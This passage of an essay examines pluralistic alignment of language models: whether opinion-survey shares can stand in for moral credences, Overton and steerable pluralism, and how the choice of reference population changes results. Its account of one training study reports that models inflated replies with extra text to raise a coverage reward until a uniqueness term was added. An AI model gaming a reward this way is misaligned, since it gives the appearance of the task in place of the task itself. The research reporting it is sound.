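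None of these reasons depends on the objectors being right. If 60 pupils ask a school canteen for meat lunches and 40 ask for vegetarian ones, the canteen treats them fairly by serving those numbers. The cook doesn't need a view on how likely vegetarians are to be right about eating meat. The 0.4 is the share of pupils with a claim to a vegetarian lunch, and that claim would be no weaker if an argument convinced the cook that eating meat was almost certainly fine.

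Public reason doesn't support a 60–40 lottery, though, because one reasonable objector can block a law as effectively as 40 can. On many versions, a law also passes if everybody can live with it, even if nobody likes it best. In an example from Barrett and Schmidt, two people both find having no law disastrous and law A acceptable. One thinks law B would be great and law C disastrous, and the other thinks the reverse. Law A passes, but a lottery between B and C would always pick a law that one of them finds disastrous.

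Barrett and Schmidt are mainly concerned with coercive laws, and a chatbot's reply doesn't coerce anyone. The asker has the most at stake in a reply, and she usually wants help with her own decision. Sampling gives the respondents equal influence over the advice she gets, but it is less clear why strangers should have any influence over it. The case for sampling is stronger when a model decides something for a whole group, such as next month's canteen menu, because the 40 then have to live with the result. Even there, dividing up the days would usually be fairer than choosing the whole month's menu with one draw.

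The two approaches are partly connected. Barrett and Schmidt argue that when a reasonable person rejects a law, there is a significant chance that she is right, so her objection is evidence against the law. They conclude that moral uncertainty supports public justification as a weighty principle, though high moral stakes can override it. They also consider treating the spread of beliefs in a society like one person's credences, but leave open how to combine people's beliefs and whose beliefs to include.

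### Dividing by credence without drawing lots

Some philosophers think a person should act in proportion to her credences. The Happier Lives Institute fellow gives the example of a banker who plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings to charity. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours helping future generations. The fellow thinks it is appropriate for her to give 60% of the money to the first cause and 40% to the second.

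Maximising expected choiceworthiness would instead lead her to give everything to health, supposing that on each theory a dollar does five times as much good when it goes to the cause that theory favours. If h is the percentage that goes to health, the expected score is 260 + 0.8h, which is 340 when she gives everything to health and 308 for the 60–40 split.

To justify the split, the fellow asks us to imagine that each theory has an agent who owns a share of the banker's money equal to the banker's credence in that theory. Each agent may spend or trade this share. This approach, called the Property Rights Theory, doesn't need a common scale for comparing what is at stake under each theory.

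An alternative to splitting the money is a lottery that sends all of it to health with probability 0.6 and to future generations with probability 0.4. On both theories in the fellow's example, a certain donation is at least as good as a gamble with the same average, so the split is at least as good as the lottery. The split is better on any risk-averse theory.

Trade can also lead to a compromise. In another of the fellow's examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend on three goods. A unit spent on the first, second or third good scores 10, 9 or −10 on the first theory and −10, 9 or 10 on the second. If each imaginary owner spent 50 units on its favourite good, the total would be 0 on both theories. If they agreed to spend everything on the middle good, it would be 900 on both. A sampling model never reaches this compromise, because it answers from one view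 at a time.

Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament inside a morally uncertain person, where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. But the option with the most votes actually wins, because a real lottery might select something that almost every delegate opposed.

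Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that the welfare of pigs matters too but not that of clams, 0.1 that the welfare of all animals matters, and 0.2 in a rule against ever eating pork. On the first view she should have the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picked a view at random in proportion to her credences, she would eat the pie with probability 0.4, even though her credence that this is wrong is 0.6. Newberry and Ord think her moral parliament would probably settle on the lentil curry, which few delegates would choose first but none would strongly oppose.

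The closest thing to philosophical support for sampling is the Property Rights Theory's treatment of indivisible choices. A random draw decides which moral theory's owner gets to choose, with each theory's chance equal to the credence in it. Over many such choices, the outcomes approach a proportional division. But the owners may bargain before the draw, and they will often agree on an option that makes it unnecessary.

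The theory's main weakness is that the size of the stakes can make no difference. If eating meat were a hundred times worse according to the view that it is wrong, that view's share would still be 0.4. The fellow replies that we cannot compare stakes across theories at all, so "a hundred times worse" has no meaning between them. MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons often make sense. For example, they claim that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights like ours than if they don't. The fellow accepts this claim but thinks it compares killing an animal with some benchmark, such as killing a person, within each theory. If MacAskill and colleagues are right, the 10 in the sum about meat is meaningful, and someone with a credence of 0.4 that eating meat is wrong has reason to give it up altogether, not just at four dinners in ten.

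## Do Overton and steerable pluralism avoid the problem?

An Overton pluralistic model doesn't draw its answers at random, and it can describe the debate about factory-farmed meat without saying that 60 people in 100 see nothing wrong with eating it. A steerable model answers from whatever view the user names. Neither has to assign a number to "not wrong", so it seems neither can treat an opinion share as a credence. But somebody still has to decide which views an Overton reply includes and what a steerable model says when the user names no view.

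### Two tests for a reasonable answer

Sorensen and colleagues define the Overton window as the set of all reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Either condition is enough, so an answer can count as reasonable because many people accept it, regardless of how credible it is.

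Suppose the 100 respondents also give their reasons. Of the 60 who say "not wrong", 25 argue that pigs can't feel pain, a popular view with strong evidence against it. Of the 40 who say "wrong", one argues that farms that routinely give animals antibiotics help to breed resistant bacteria, which endanger people. That view is rare but well argued. Whether each view enters the window depends on the rule for inclusion.

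| Rule | "Pigs can't feel pain" (25 in 100) | "Resistant bacteria" (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence test only | out | in |
| Prevalence test only | in | out |
| Either test is enough | in | in |
| Both tests required | out | out |

Sorensen and colleagues include a view if it passes either test. This rule is the least likely to leave out a view that turns out to be right, but it can let in claims that people have already disproved. If 60 of the 100 respondents think 91 is prime, "91 is prime" passes the prevalence test. Sorensen and colleagues presumably don't want this, because they introduce the window for questions with no established correct answer, and they allow developers to add restrictions, for example on grounds of safety.

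By their definition, an answer is likewise correct if it has been conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds agree with it. Hardly anything in ethics can be conclusively verified, so a moral answer will usually count as correct only if it passes the majority test. If the meat producers' advertising campaign went on until 97 in 100 people across all backgrounds said "not wrong", that answer would become correct by this definition, although no argument had changed. The objectors' view could still count as reasonable if it passed the evidence test, but the definitions don't settle whether a model should mention a reasonable answer when the question already has a correct one.

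### A list without weights

An Overton pluralistic model avoids treating 0.6 as the credence because it gives no credence. An answer is either in the window or out of it, so a model that presents both "wrong" and "not wrong" could have a credence of 0.98 in "not wrong", or of 0.02.

Opinion shares still affect which answers fall inside the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could survey a population, group similar answers, poll people on which are reasonable, and drop any answer below a minimum level of support. If the minimum is 5%, an answer stays in every reply when its support falls from 60% to 6%, but disappears from all of them if its support then falls to 4%.

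The poll's question also matters, because people can find a view reasonable without holding it. Only one respondent in 100 gave the argument about bacteria, but most, including many who eat meat, might call it reasonable if asked. A poll about reasonableness therefore comes closer to the evidence test than a poll about agreement, though it still relies on the judgement of the same 100 people.

A reader who gets a list of views without weights may supply her own, most obviously by weighting them equally. If the list is "wrong" and "not wrong", each gets a credence of 0.5. But if the reply splits "not wrong" into two views, that pigs can't feel pain and that animals have no moral standing, "not wrong" gets two thirds. Wu and Bodhwani point out a similar problem in systems that combine the outputs of several models. If every component counts equally, splitting one perspective into two can increase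 its influence without any change in human opinion.

### False balance, and two numbers that could correct it

Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined Overton window can lead to false balance, where a model presents a weak view and a strong one as equally strong. They suggest showing "the support or certainty" for each reasonable answer alongside the answer itself, but add that current language models struggle with this.

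"Support" most naturally means the opinion share and "certainty" means a credence, so they are different numbers. If "support" meant support from the evidence, the two would be much closer. A flat Earth has 10% support in the survey that Wagner and Abend cite, but it deserves practically no credence. The argument about bacteria has 1% support, but someone who had read the medical research might give it a high credence. The philosopher whose credence in "not wrong" was 0.3 would attach 0.3 to an answer with 60% support.

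A reply that puts "60%" next to "not wrong" therefore has to explain what the figure measures. If it is a share of opinion, the reply should name the population. Even a clearly labeled figure may influence the reader, as the split of opinion did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Stating what share of people hold each view also wouldn't correct the kind of false balance that misleads readers about what is true. Readers would need to know how strong the case for each view is, which requires a credence or something like one, so a developer who chose Overton pluralism to avoid stating moral credences would still need them.

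### Letting the holders of a view decide

Once there is a list of views, somebody has to judge whether a reply covers them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, left this to the people who hold each view. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. (Participants from another country might have produced a different window.)

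Each participant received three of 60 questions, such as whether the government should impose stricter gun control. They wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight language models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the fraction of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

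Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 and averaged 0.39. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. Even when Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.69.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite the definition of a reasonable answer with both its tests, but their benchmark doesn't test for evidence. Its window consists of whatever groups emerge from the votes. If one group believed that pigs can't feel pain, a model would score higher by making that group's members feel represented. The argument about bacteria would not affect the score unless the sample included people who accepted it.

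Some of these groups are also tiny. The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so about 60 people answered each question. Those who answered the gun control question formed six groups, one of which held about 5% of them, or three people. Whether a reply covers that group's viewpoint depends on three ratings.

The main score counts every viewpoint equally, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version weighted by prevalence, so that leaving out a very rare view lowers a model's score less. Suppose a reply on gun control covers only two of the six views, one that laws should be stricter, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed view held by 5%. It scores 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and about 0.66 with them. The weighted score is the share of participants who belong to a group whose view the reply covers.

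If the weights were credences and exactly one view were correct, the same sum would be the probability that the reply includes the correct view. A reply that covered only "not wrong" would score 0.6 with the survey's shares as weights and 0.3 with the philosopher's credences. Weighting by prevalence makes sense for representing people, but not for checking whether a reply includes the correct view.

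*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for a different reason. It argues that adding perspectives to a reply always improves its score, although in practice adding one group's view may lower another group's approval, and long replies are harder to read. The claim about the score is true of the mathematical definition, but perhaps not of the ratings, because people rate a reply as a whole. A participant may feel less represented by a reply that gives her view one paragraph in six than by one that simply agrees with her.

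Because human studies are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could predict the participants' ratings on the 15 most political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from human ratings and from Gemini's predictions. But each test replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Ranking all eight models by their reported scores from Gemini's predictions gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The scores are close together, so small errors can change the order, but the result gives little reason to replace human raters with an automatic judge.

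### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present many views without being prompted to. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations paired with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. Fu and colleagues removed redundant perspectives. Where too few were left, they used another language model to write more, and people checked these too. This gave them 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

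They then trained a small program to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning. It matches each perspective in a model's reply with at most one perspective on the reference list, and ignores pairs that are not similar enough. The reward has three parts:

- up to 1.5 for coverage, which is the fraction of the reference perspectives that the reply matches;
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, which is the fraction of the reply's own perspectives that don't repeat one another;
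- up to 0.2 for following the required format.

For each situation, the model writes several replies, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. A reply that matches three of five reference perspectives gets a coverage score of 1.2.

The uniqueness reward was needed to make reply length level off during training. Without it, replies kept growing longer, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model inflating its coverage with extra text.

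The table compares their best model with other systems. The entailment score is a program's average estimate, out of 100, of the probability that a reply implies each reference perspective. The last column is a score on an altered version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. Modular Pluralism is an earlier system that combines comments from several models, each trained on the texts of a different community.

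| System | Entailment score | Altered benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after the new training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to give several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The training clearly helped the small model, which beat the much larger GPT-5.4 on the first measure and came close to it on the second. Its advantage is largest on the measure most like its training, where the reference perspectives come from the same data.

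The last column isn't comparable with the scores of 0.35 to 0.42 from human ratings, because Fu and colleagues used a language model as the judge and changed its instructions. Under the original instructions, the judge assessed whether a whole reply would make a particular person feel represented, and Fu and colleagues found that this often favoured replies that took one side. Under their version, the judge assesses whether the reply contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. They acknowledge that this changes what "represented" means. Under the new instructions, a meat eater could count as represented by a reply that gave her view fairly and then five others she rejects.

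The reward doesn't depend on how many people hold a perspective or how good the arguments for it are. A model gets the same reward for matching the claim that pigs can't feel pain as for matching the argument about bacteria, if both are on the list. Fu and colleagues call the items on the list human reference perspectives, but most began as language model output that reviewers accepted. The researchers also warn that the data may be biased towards the values of majority groups.

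Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, took their list from people instead, by breaking natural online discussions into separate claims. They then tested how many of those claims a model's reply covered. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a language model judges the coverage. Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed her own belief, so someone who mentions that she eats bacon may hear less of the case against it.

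A model can easily raise its coverage by adding views, so Wu and Bodhwani argue that testers should also measure validity, the fraction of a reply's views that appear on the human reference list. If the list has four views and a reply gives eight, three of which are on the list, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/8. This penalizes a model for inventing positions. But a view is valid because people support it or regard it as defensible, and if a tester only counts supporters, validity is another prevalence test. It would then count the claim that pigs can't feel pain as valid and exclude a good argument that no respondent had thought of.

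### Answers that depend on a stated view

A steerable model gives conditional answers, such as "on this view, the act is wrong". Anyone can accept that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong if animals' suffering counts as much as people's, whether or not they think it does. The model can therefore give such answers without any credence in the view itself.

The connection with moral credences is simple. For a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is correct,

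credence in "wrong" = the sum, over the theories, of (credence in the theory) × (credence in "wrong" if that theory is correct).

A steerable model can supply the second factor and leave the first to the user. Suppose its credence that eating the meat is wrong is 0.95 if animals' suffering counts fully and 0.05 if animals have no moral standing. The second number is above zero because the harm to people might be enough to make it wrong. A user with credences of 0.3 and 0.7 in these theories should then have a credence of 0.32 in "wrong", and a user with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 should have 0.77. The model gives both users the same information and doesn't use the opinion shares to produce it.

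A steerable model's conditional answers can still be inaccurate. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives risk stereotyping the people who hold them. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model that changes its answers when steered may still not match the target group. Suppose 70% of some religious group think eating the meat is wrong, and an unsteered model says "wrong" 40% of the time. If it says "wrong" 95% of the time when asked to answer as a member of the group, its answers have shifted by 55 percentage points, but its distance from the group has shrunk only from 30 points to 25.

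The main limit of this approach is that many people who ask a moral question don't know which theory to start from. Jane, the diner who finds two opposite views of animal welfare plausible, could reasonably ask the model to answer according to whichever view is most likely to be correct, but the model can't do that without credences in the theories.

### When nobody chooses the view

Most users will ask whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong without naming a perspective, so the model needs a default. It could give the most common view, which relies on opinion shares, or the view most likely to be correct, which relies on credences. It could also give an Overton-style reply, but the earlier difficulties with the window would apply. (*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that standard alignment methods already push models towards longer replies that combine several answers.)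 A chatbot can ask the user which view she has in mind, but a system that has to decide thousands of cases alone cannot.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, show how much unsteered models can differ. They gave ten language models 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial and asked whether the right had been violated. From the models' decisions, they estimated how much weight each model put on 45 features of a case, such as delays or access to a lawyer, and compared these weights with the court's own. On their scale, 1 means the same pattern of weights, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern. Without guidance, the models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84.

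Telling the models which features the court treated as important helped some of those that had started far from the court's policy. GPT-5.4-nano, which had started lowest, gained 0.91, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.68. So a developer can sometimes steer a model to a specified policy, but an organization that doesn't do so gets whatever policy the model already has.

Weller and Barkett then gave five of the models old German consumer credit decisions. The models judged the same 600 applicants, half of whom were good risks. One model rated 5.5% of them as good risks and another rated 68%, and both were right only about half the time. Steering brought the models only slightly closer to the lender's policy, partly because they did not readily give more weight to protected attributes such as sex and foreign-worker status, which the lender had weighted about as heavily as some legitimate factors.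 Weller and Barkett conclude that closer agreement with such a policy is not always desirable.

A steerable model therefore also needs a list of permitted perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule some out, such as those that involve hate speech, and say that this raises much the same difficulties as deciding which answers are reasonable. The width of the permitted range is a separate choice from the default answer. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes a framework by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi that maps which political views a model will express and which it will refuse, and reports that this range is distinct from the model's average political position. Two models could both answer "not wrong" by default while only one would argue the other side if asked.

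Developers can sometimes set these limits without judging how popular or credible a view is. A bank has good reason to stop a model from marking down foreign workers, even if most of its customers would approve, because the law forbids it. A developer might reasonably let a novelist use a model to speak for a character who enjoys hurting animals, though almost nobody thinks such cruelty is right, because the reply is unlikely to harm anyone. But if a developer forbids a model to argue that eating meat is wrong, or that it is fine, because no reasonable person could think so, the developer is relying on one of the two tests for a reasonable answer, popularity or credibility, and should say which.

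## What changes when a different reference population is chosen?

The 60–40 split on factory-farmed meat came from a hypothetical group of 100 people, and another 100 people might have split 20–80. A model that matched the first group perfectly would match the second poorly, even though neither the model nor our knowledge of factory farming had changed. The claim that a model matches human opinion therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which population.

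The claim about meat stays the same whoever answers the survey, so a credence in it has meaning without reference to a population. A person who learns how the second group split may have good reason to revise her credence, because those answers are new evidence to her. If she already knew how both groups split, being told to use the second group instead of the first gives her no reason to revise it.

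Wu and Bodhwani classify each claim that a model is pluralistic by its objective and its human reference. The objective is which of the three kinds of pluralism the model is meant to achieve. The human reference is the people whose answers define success, who may be an undivided population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as older women. Of the 18 entries for distributional pluralism in their review, ten concern countries or regions, five concern subgroups and three concern an undivided population.

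OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both compare a model's answers with human survey answers, but they use different reference populations. OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from American opinion polls, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele's *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Santurkar and colleagues built it and used it to compare nine language models with demographic groups in the United States. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, gives the spread of answers for each country. A model could match Americans closely on OpinionQA and still differ greatly from most of the countries in GlobalOpinionQA, and both results would be correct.

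### Two countries, several totals

Suppose 80% of people in one country say eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong, and 20% of people in a neighbouring country say so. The first country has three times as many people. The share for the two countries together is a weighted average,

share = w × 0.8 + (1 − w) × 0.2,

where w is the weight on the larger country. If each person counts equally, w is 0.75 and the share is 0.65. If each country counts equally, w is 0.5 and so is the share. The table adds two more cases.

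| Who counts equally | Weight on people in the larger country | Share who say "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Each country | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each user of the model, if nine in ten live in the smaller country | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Each country, after the larger one splits into three equal parts | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Every row has a sensible use. A pollster who studies the whole region would count people, an international body might count countries, and a company might count its customers. In the last row, a change of borders raises the target by 15 points even though nobody's opinion about meat has changed.

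All four rows use the same two surveys, so someone who has read both has the same evidence whichever row she looks at. Her credence in "not wrong" might reasonably be 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the arguments and how far she trusts each country's judgement, but it can't reasonably change from 0.65 to 0.26 just because she thinks about customers instead of persons.

### Errors that a matching total can hide

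A model can match the total population and still make serious mistakes about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size that choose between two options. Among humans, 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A, but a model reverses these figures when it answers for each group. Overall, 50% choose option A in both the human and model answers, so the total variation distance between them is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

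One remedy is to test smaller groups separately, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that each division leaves fewer respondents in each group. If a pollster divides 1,000 people by two sexes, five age bands and four religions, the 40 groups have 25 members on average. A share estimated from 25 people can easily be off by ten percentage points, and a model that matched it would reproduce that sampling error.

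Correcting a model for some groups can leave others the worst matched. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared the answers of three open models, built in the United States, Poland and China, with people's answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Each model answered as 63 kinds of person, defined by country, sex, age and education. The researchers then gave the Polish model brief extra training on the five kinds it matched worst. All five matches improved, and the measured mismatch fell by 16.8%. But the worst-matched people had been Americans before the training and were elderly Chinese afterward.

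Even a model that matches every group on every question can misrepresent people, because a person's answers to different questions are related. Among Ann, Ben and Carla, two accept the first premise of the argument about pigs, two accept the second, and two reject the conclusion. A model that drew each answer independently, giving the majority answer with probability 2/3, would match all three shares. But with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.30, it would accept both premises and reject the conclusion, which is contradictory and which none of the three people does.

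In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for a related failure. They tried two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer the World Values Survey like each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They either told the model which group to speak for or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions that an earlier team had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. For every group, they drew 500 answers to each of 193 questions. OpinionGPT came closer than the unmodified model to the share of people choosing each answer in all ten groups, and the instructed model came closer in nine.

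Williams and colleagues then checked which answers rise and fall together from group to group. If groups that care more about family also tend to care more about respect for authority, a faithful model's answers should show the same link. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of links as among humans and 0 means no relation, OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the instructed model 0.158, while two random halves of the human respondents scored 0.999 when compared with each other. OpinionGPT was better at single questions but slightly worse at the links between them, and both models did poorly on the links.

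This result comes from one small model, and the links are between the averages of ten groups, not between one person's answers. Williams and colleagues also drew each answer independently. They note that a tester could instead have the model fill in a whole questionnaire, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. That might do better, but until someone shows that it does, a good match on separate questions is weak evidence that a model has captured the outlook of any population.

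### Countries

Real countries can differ by more than the invented ones. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), adults in 25 countries judged nine behaviours. The choice of country matters little for contraception and divorce, since in nearly all 25 countries two thirds or more of adults consider them either morally acceptable or not a moral issue. It matters a great deal for abortion, which at least half the adults in the Latin American and African countries call morally unacceptable, while the vast majority in most of the European countries consider it acceptable or not a moral issue.

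The countries differ most on homosexuality. Religion News Service reports that 96% of Nigerians and 93% of Indonesians in the survey called it morally wrong, compared with 39% of Americans and 5% of both Swedes and Germans. Giving Nigeria and Sweden equal weight produces a combined share of about 50%. Weighting them by adult population raises it to about 90%, because Nigeria has more than ten times as many adults as Sweden.

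A model could match the spread of opinion in either country perfectly, but one person who has seen both surveys can't reasonably hold credences of both 0.96 and 0.05 in the same moral claim. If right and wrong depend on the society, there are two claims, one about Nigeria and one about Sweden. The shares would still be the wrong credences, because on the simplest view of that kind, the majority in each country is right about its own country.

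The option "not a moral issue" is a further complication, because a person who thinks abortion is permissible after weighing serious reasons against it disagrees with a person who thinks there is nothing to weigh. Combining their answers makes sense if a model only has to avoid calling abortion wrong, but it would misdescribe both people if the model has to explain what they think.

Many systems end up with one country as their reference population without anyone having decided that they should. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with nationally representative surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. Each model's score reflected how far its probabilities would have to move along a scale of answers to match the public's, with 100% for a perfect match. GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and about 90.2%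 on those that did. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6% and about 89.9%.

Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because a model that always gave 50–50 would score 90% on a yes-or-no question that splits the public 60–40. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the models consistently misrepresent religious views in particular, but their evidence is mixed. Two other measures of distance, which run from 0 to 1, changed by less than 0.02 on the religious questions. In their finer breakdown, GPT-4o-Mini did worst on questions about demographics such as age and income, and Gemini did slightly worse on a leftover group of non-religious questions than on religious ones.

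Their results on language bear more directly on the choice of population. Three small open models moved closer to a country's answers on religious questions when prompted in a local language instead of English. For Google's Gemma-3 in Sri Lanka, a prompt in Sinhala reduced one measure of distance from 0.47 to 0.32, but another only from 0.49 to 0.47. Adding words such as "You are a citizen of" and the country's name also moved models' answers towards those of the local public.

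Giving different answers in different languages is good behaviour for a model that is supposed to match whoever is asking, but it would be odd in a model that was reporting moral credences. A Sri Lankan who asks in Sinhala and again in English whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong is asking the same question. If the model puts "not wrong" at 0.4 in one language and 0.6 in the other, at most one of those figures can be the credence that its evidence supports.

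### The public of 1958

Choosing a reference population also means choosing a date. When Gallup, an American polling company, first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between Black people and white people, 4% did. Approval was 36% in 1978, 64% in 1997, 87% in 2013 and 94% in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*.

A model matched to Americans in 1958 would have approved in about four replies out of 100. Without updates, its distance from the public on this question would have been 0.90 by 2021. Approval rose by about 1.4 percentage points a year on average, so a model matched to a ten-year-old survey would typically have been off by about 14 points.

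In 1958, 4% was presumably an accurate figure for the share of people who approved of interracial marriage. But 0.04 was a terrible credence that interracial marriage is morally acceptable, and nearly everyone today would say it was terrible even then. On MacAskill and colleagues' view that fundamental moral truths could not have been otherwise, interracial marriage was no more wrong in 1958 than in 2021. New evidence can justify a large change in credence even when the truth stays the same, but the case for letting two adults marry whatever their race didn't depend on anything discovered in the 1960s.

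Later populations were clearly better judges of this question, since we have reasons apart from the date to think their answer is right. Opinion can also get worse over time, so a developer can't assume that the newest survey is the best evidence. Suppose the share of people who see nothing wrong with factory farming fell from 60% to 4% over the next 60 years. The change would be strong evidence against the practice if people had changed their minds after seeing what happens on the farms, but weaker evidence if cheap substitutes had merely made the practice easy to condemn. A model built to match public opinion would have to follow the change in either case.

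Gallup's figures also depend on the question and on who answers. Its 1965 and 1968 results seem to contradict each other because Gallup asked in 1965 whether interracial marriage should be a crime and in 1968 whether people approved of it. Gallup also reports that a gap in approval between racial groups has nearly closed. In earlier decades, a model matched to Black Americans would therefore have given noticeably different answers from one matched to white Americans, and the national figure describes neither group.

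### Philosophers

If a developer wants a population whose opinions are good evidence, moral philosophers are an obvious candidate because they know the arguments. In 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of those invited, completed an online survey of their views. The survey found that 48% thought eating animals was permissible in ordinary circumstances and about 45% thought it impermissible, including 18% who also ruled out animal products such as milk. A model that matched philosophers instead of the 100 invented respondents would therefore have to answer "not wrong" a little less often, though the philosophers' question was about eating animals in general.

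The philosophers are much further from some of the public on abortion. About 82% of them considered first-trimester abortion permissible when there are no special circumstances, and 13% considered it impermissible. In the Latin American and African countries that Pew Research Center surveyed, half or more of adults called abortion morally unacceptable, and abortion was among the most divisive issues in the 2014 American poll that Sherman discusses. The philosophers' question specified an early abortion, which people tend to judge less harshly, and this may explain some of the gap.

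The philosophers' answers about moral theories, which are close to the figures Takeshita and colleagues used, need adjusting before they can serve as credences. Including the 18% who gave some other answer, the shares add up to about 118%, because respondents could endorse more than one theory. Only 21% endorsed consequentialism alone, 20% deontology alone and 25% virtue ethics alone. It would be hard to ask the general public the same question, because most people would not know the terms.

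The philosophers surveyed are also a particular group of people. Men outnumbered women by almost four to one, and more than half of the respondents worked in the United States. The survey's organizers said that philosophers' opinions might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but they declined to claim that it does. Philosophers who answered both this survey and a similar one in 2009 had mostly changed their views very little.

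In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. A strong moral expert knows the correct moral position, or at least reliably believes it, and draws correct conclusions from it. A weak moral expert knows several positions that people think might be correct and is good at working out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers can help the public even if they are only weak experts.

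Mintz-Woo has several reasons for not relying on strong expertise. A political scientist or a literary critic might reach the correct moral position as reliably as a philosopher. Even if one profession did better, there is no generally reliable way to find out which. Philosophers with access to the same information also disagree widely. Their training is better evidence of weak expertise. Mintz-Woo cites research by Prinzing and Vazquez in which studying philosophy predicted stronger reasoning skills, but he allows that philosophers' moral judgements may be as open to bias as other people's.

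Reasoning well doesn't by itself make someone more likely to be right. Suppose a philosopher always reasons correctly from her premises, while her neighbour makes a mistake 20% of the time and reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose also that the right premises lead to the right answer about eating meat and the wrong premises lead to the wrong one. If each has a 60% chance of starting from the right premises, the philosopher is right 60% of the time and her neighbour 56%. If the chance is 40%, the philosopher is right 40% of the time and her neighbour 44%, because he sometimes starts from the wrong premises and reaches the right answer by mistake.

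In practice, working out implications can also improve the premises, since an absurd implication is a reason to give one of them up. That is some reason to expect philosophers to do better than chance, but we can't tell from this how much better.

Mintz-Woo proposes that philosophers explain what follows from each moral theory and that members of the public then weigh the theories for themselves. On this account, a person who is unsure about eating meat would learn more from philosophers' arguments about animals than from the fact that 45% of philosophers are against eating them. The proposal also suggests that a model can use philosophers' work without matching their opinions. A steerable answer needs claims about what is wrong if a given theory is correct, and the model can take these from philosophers.

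### Whom a model serves and who is likely to be right

The reasons so far for preferring one population to another have been about evidence. Another reason is that some people have a claim to influence what a system does. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask whether distributional pluralism should reflect global users, local communities, subject experts or historically marginalized groups. They call the choice inherently normative and don't think statistics can settle it.

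They also object that the spread of opinion is not neutral. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, they describe society as a set of fields, such as medicine and law, in which some people have more authority than others to define what counts as knowledge. People form their opinions under these inequalities, so a model that copies them may reproduce old biases and exclusions while appearing impartial. In 1958, for example, many American states still made interracial marriage a crime, and the law and public opinion probably reinforced each other.

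Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting people's views by expertise, fairness and institutional role as well as by how common the views are. They would also show users which populations contributed to an answer and perhaps let users choose among them. They haven't yet tested this design.

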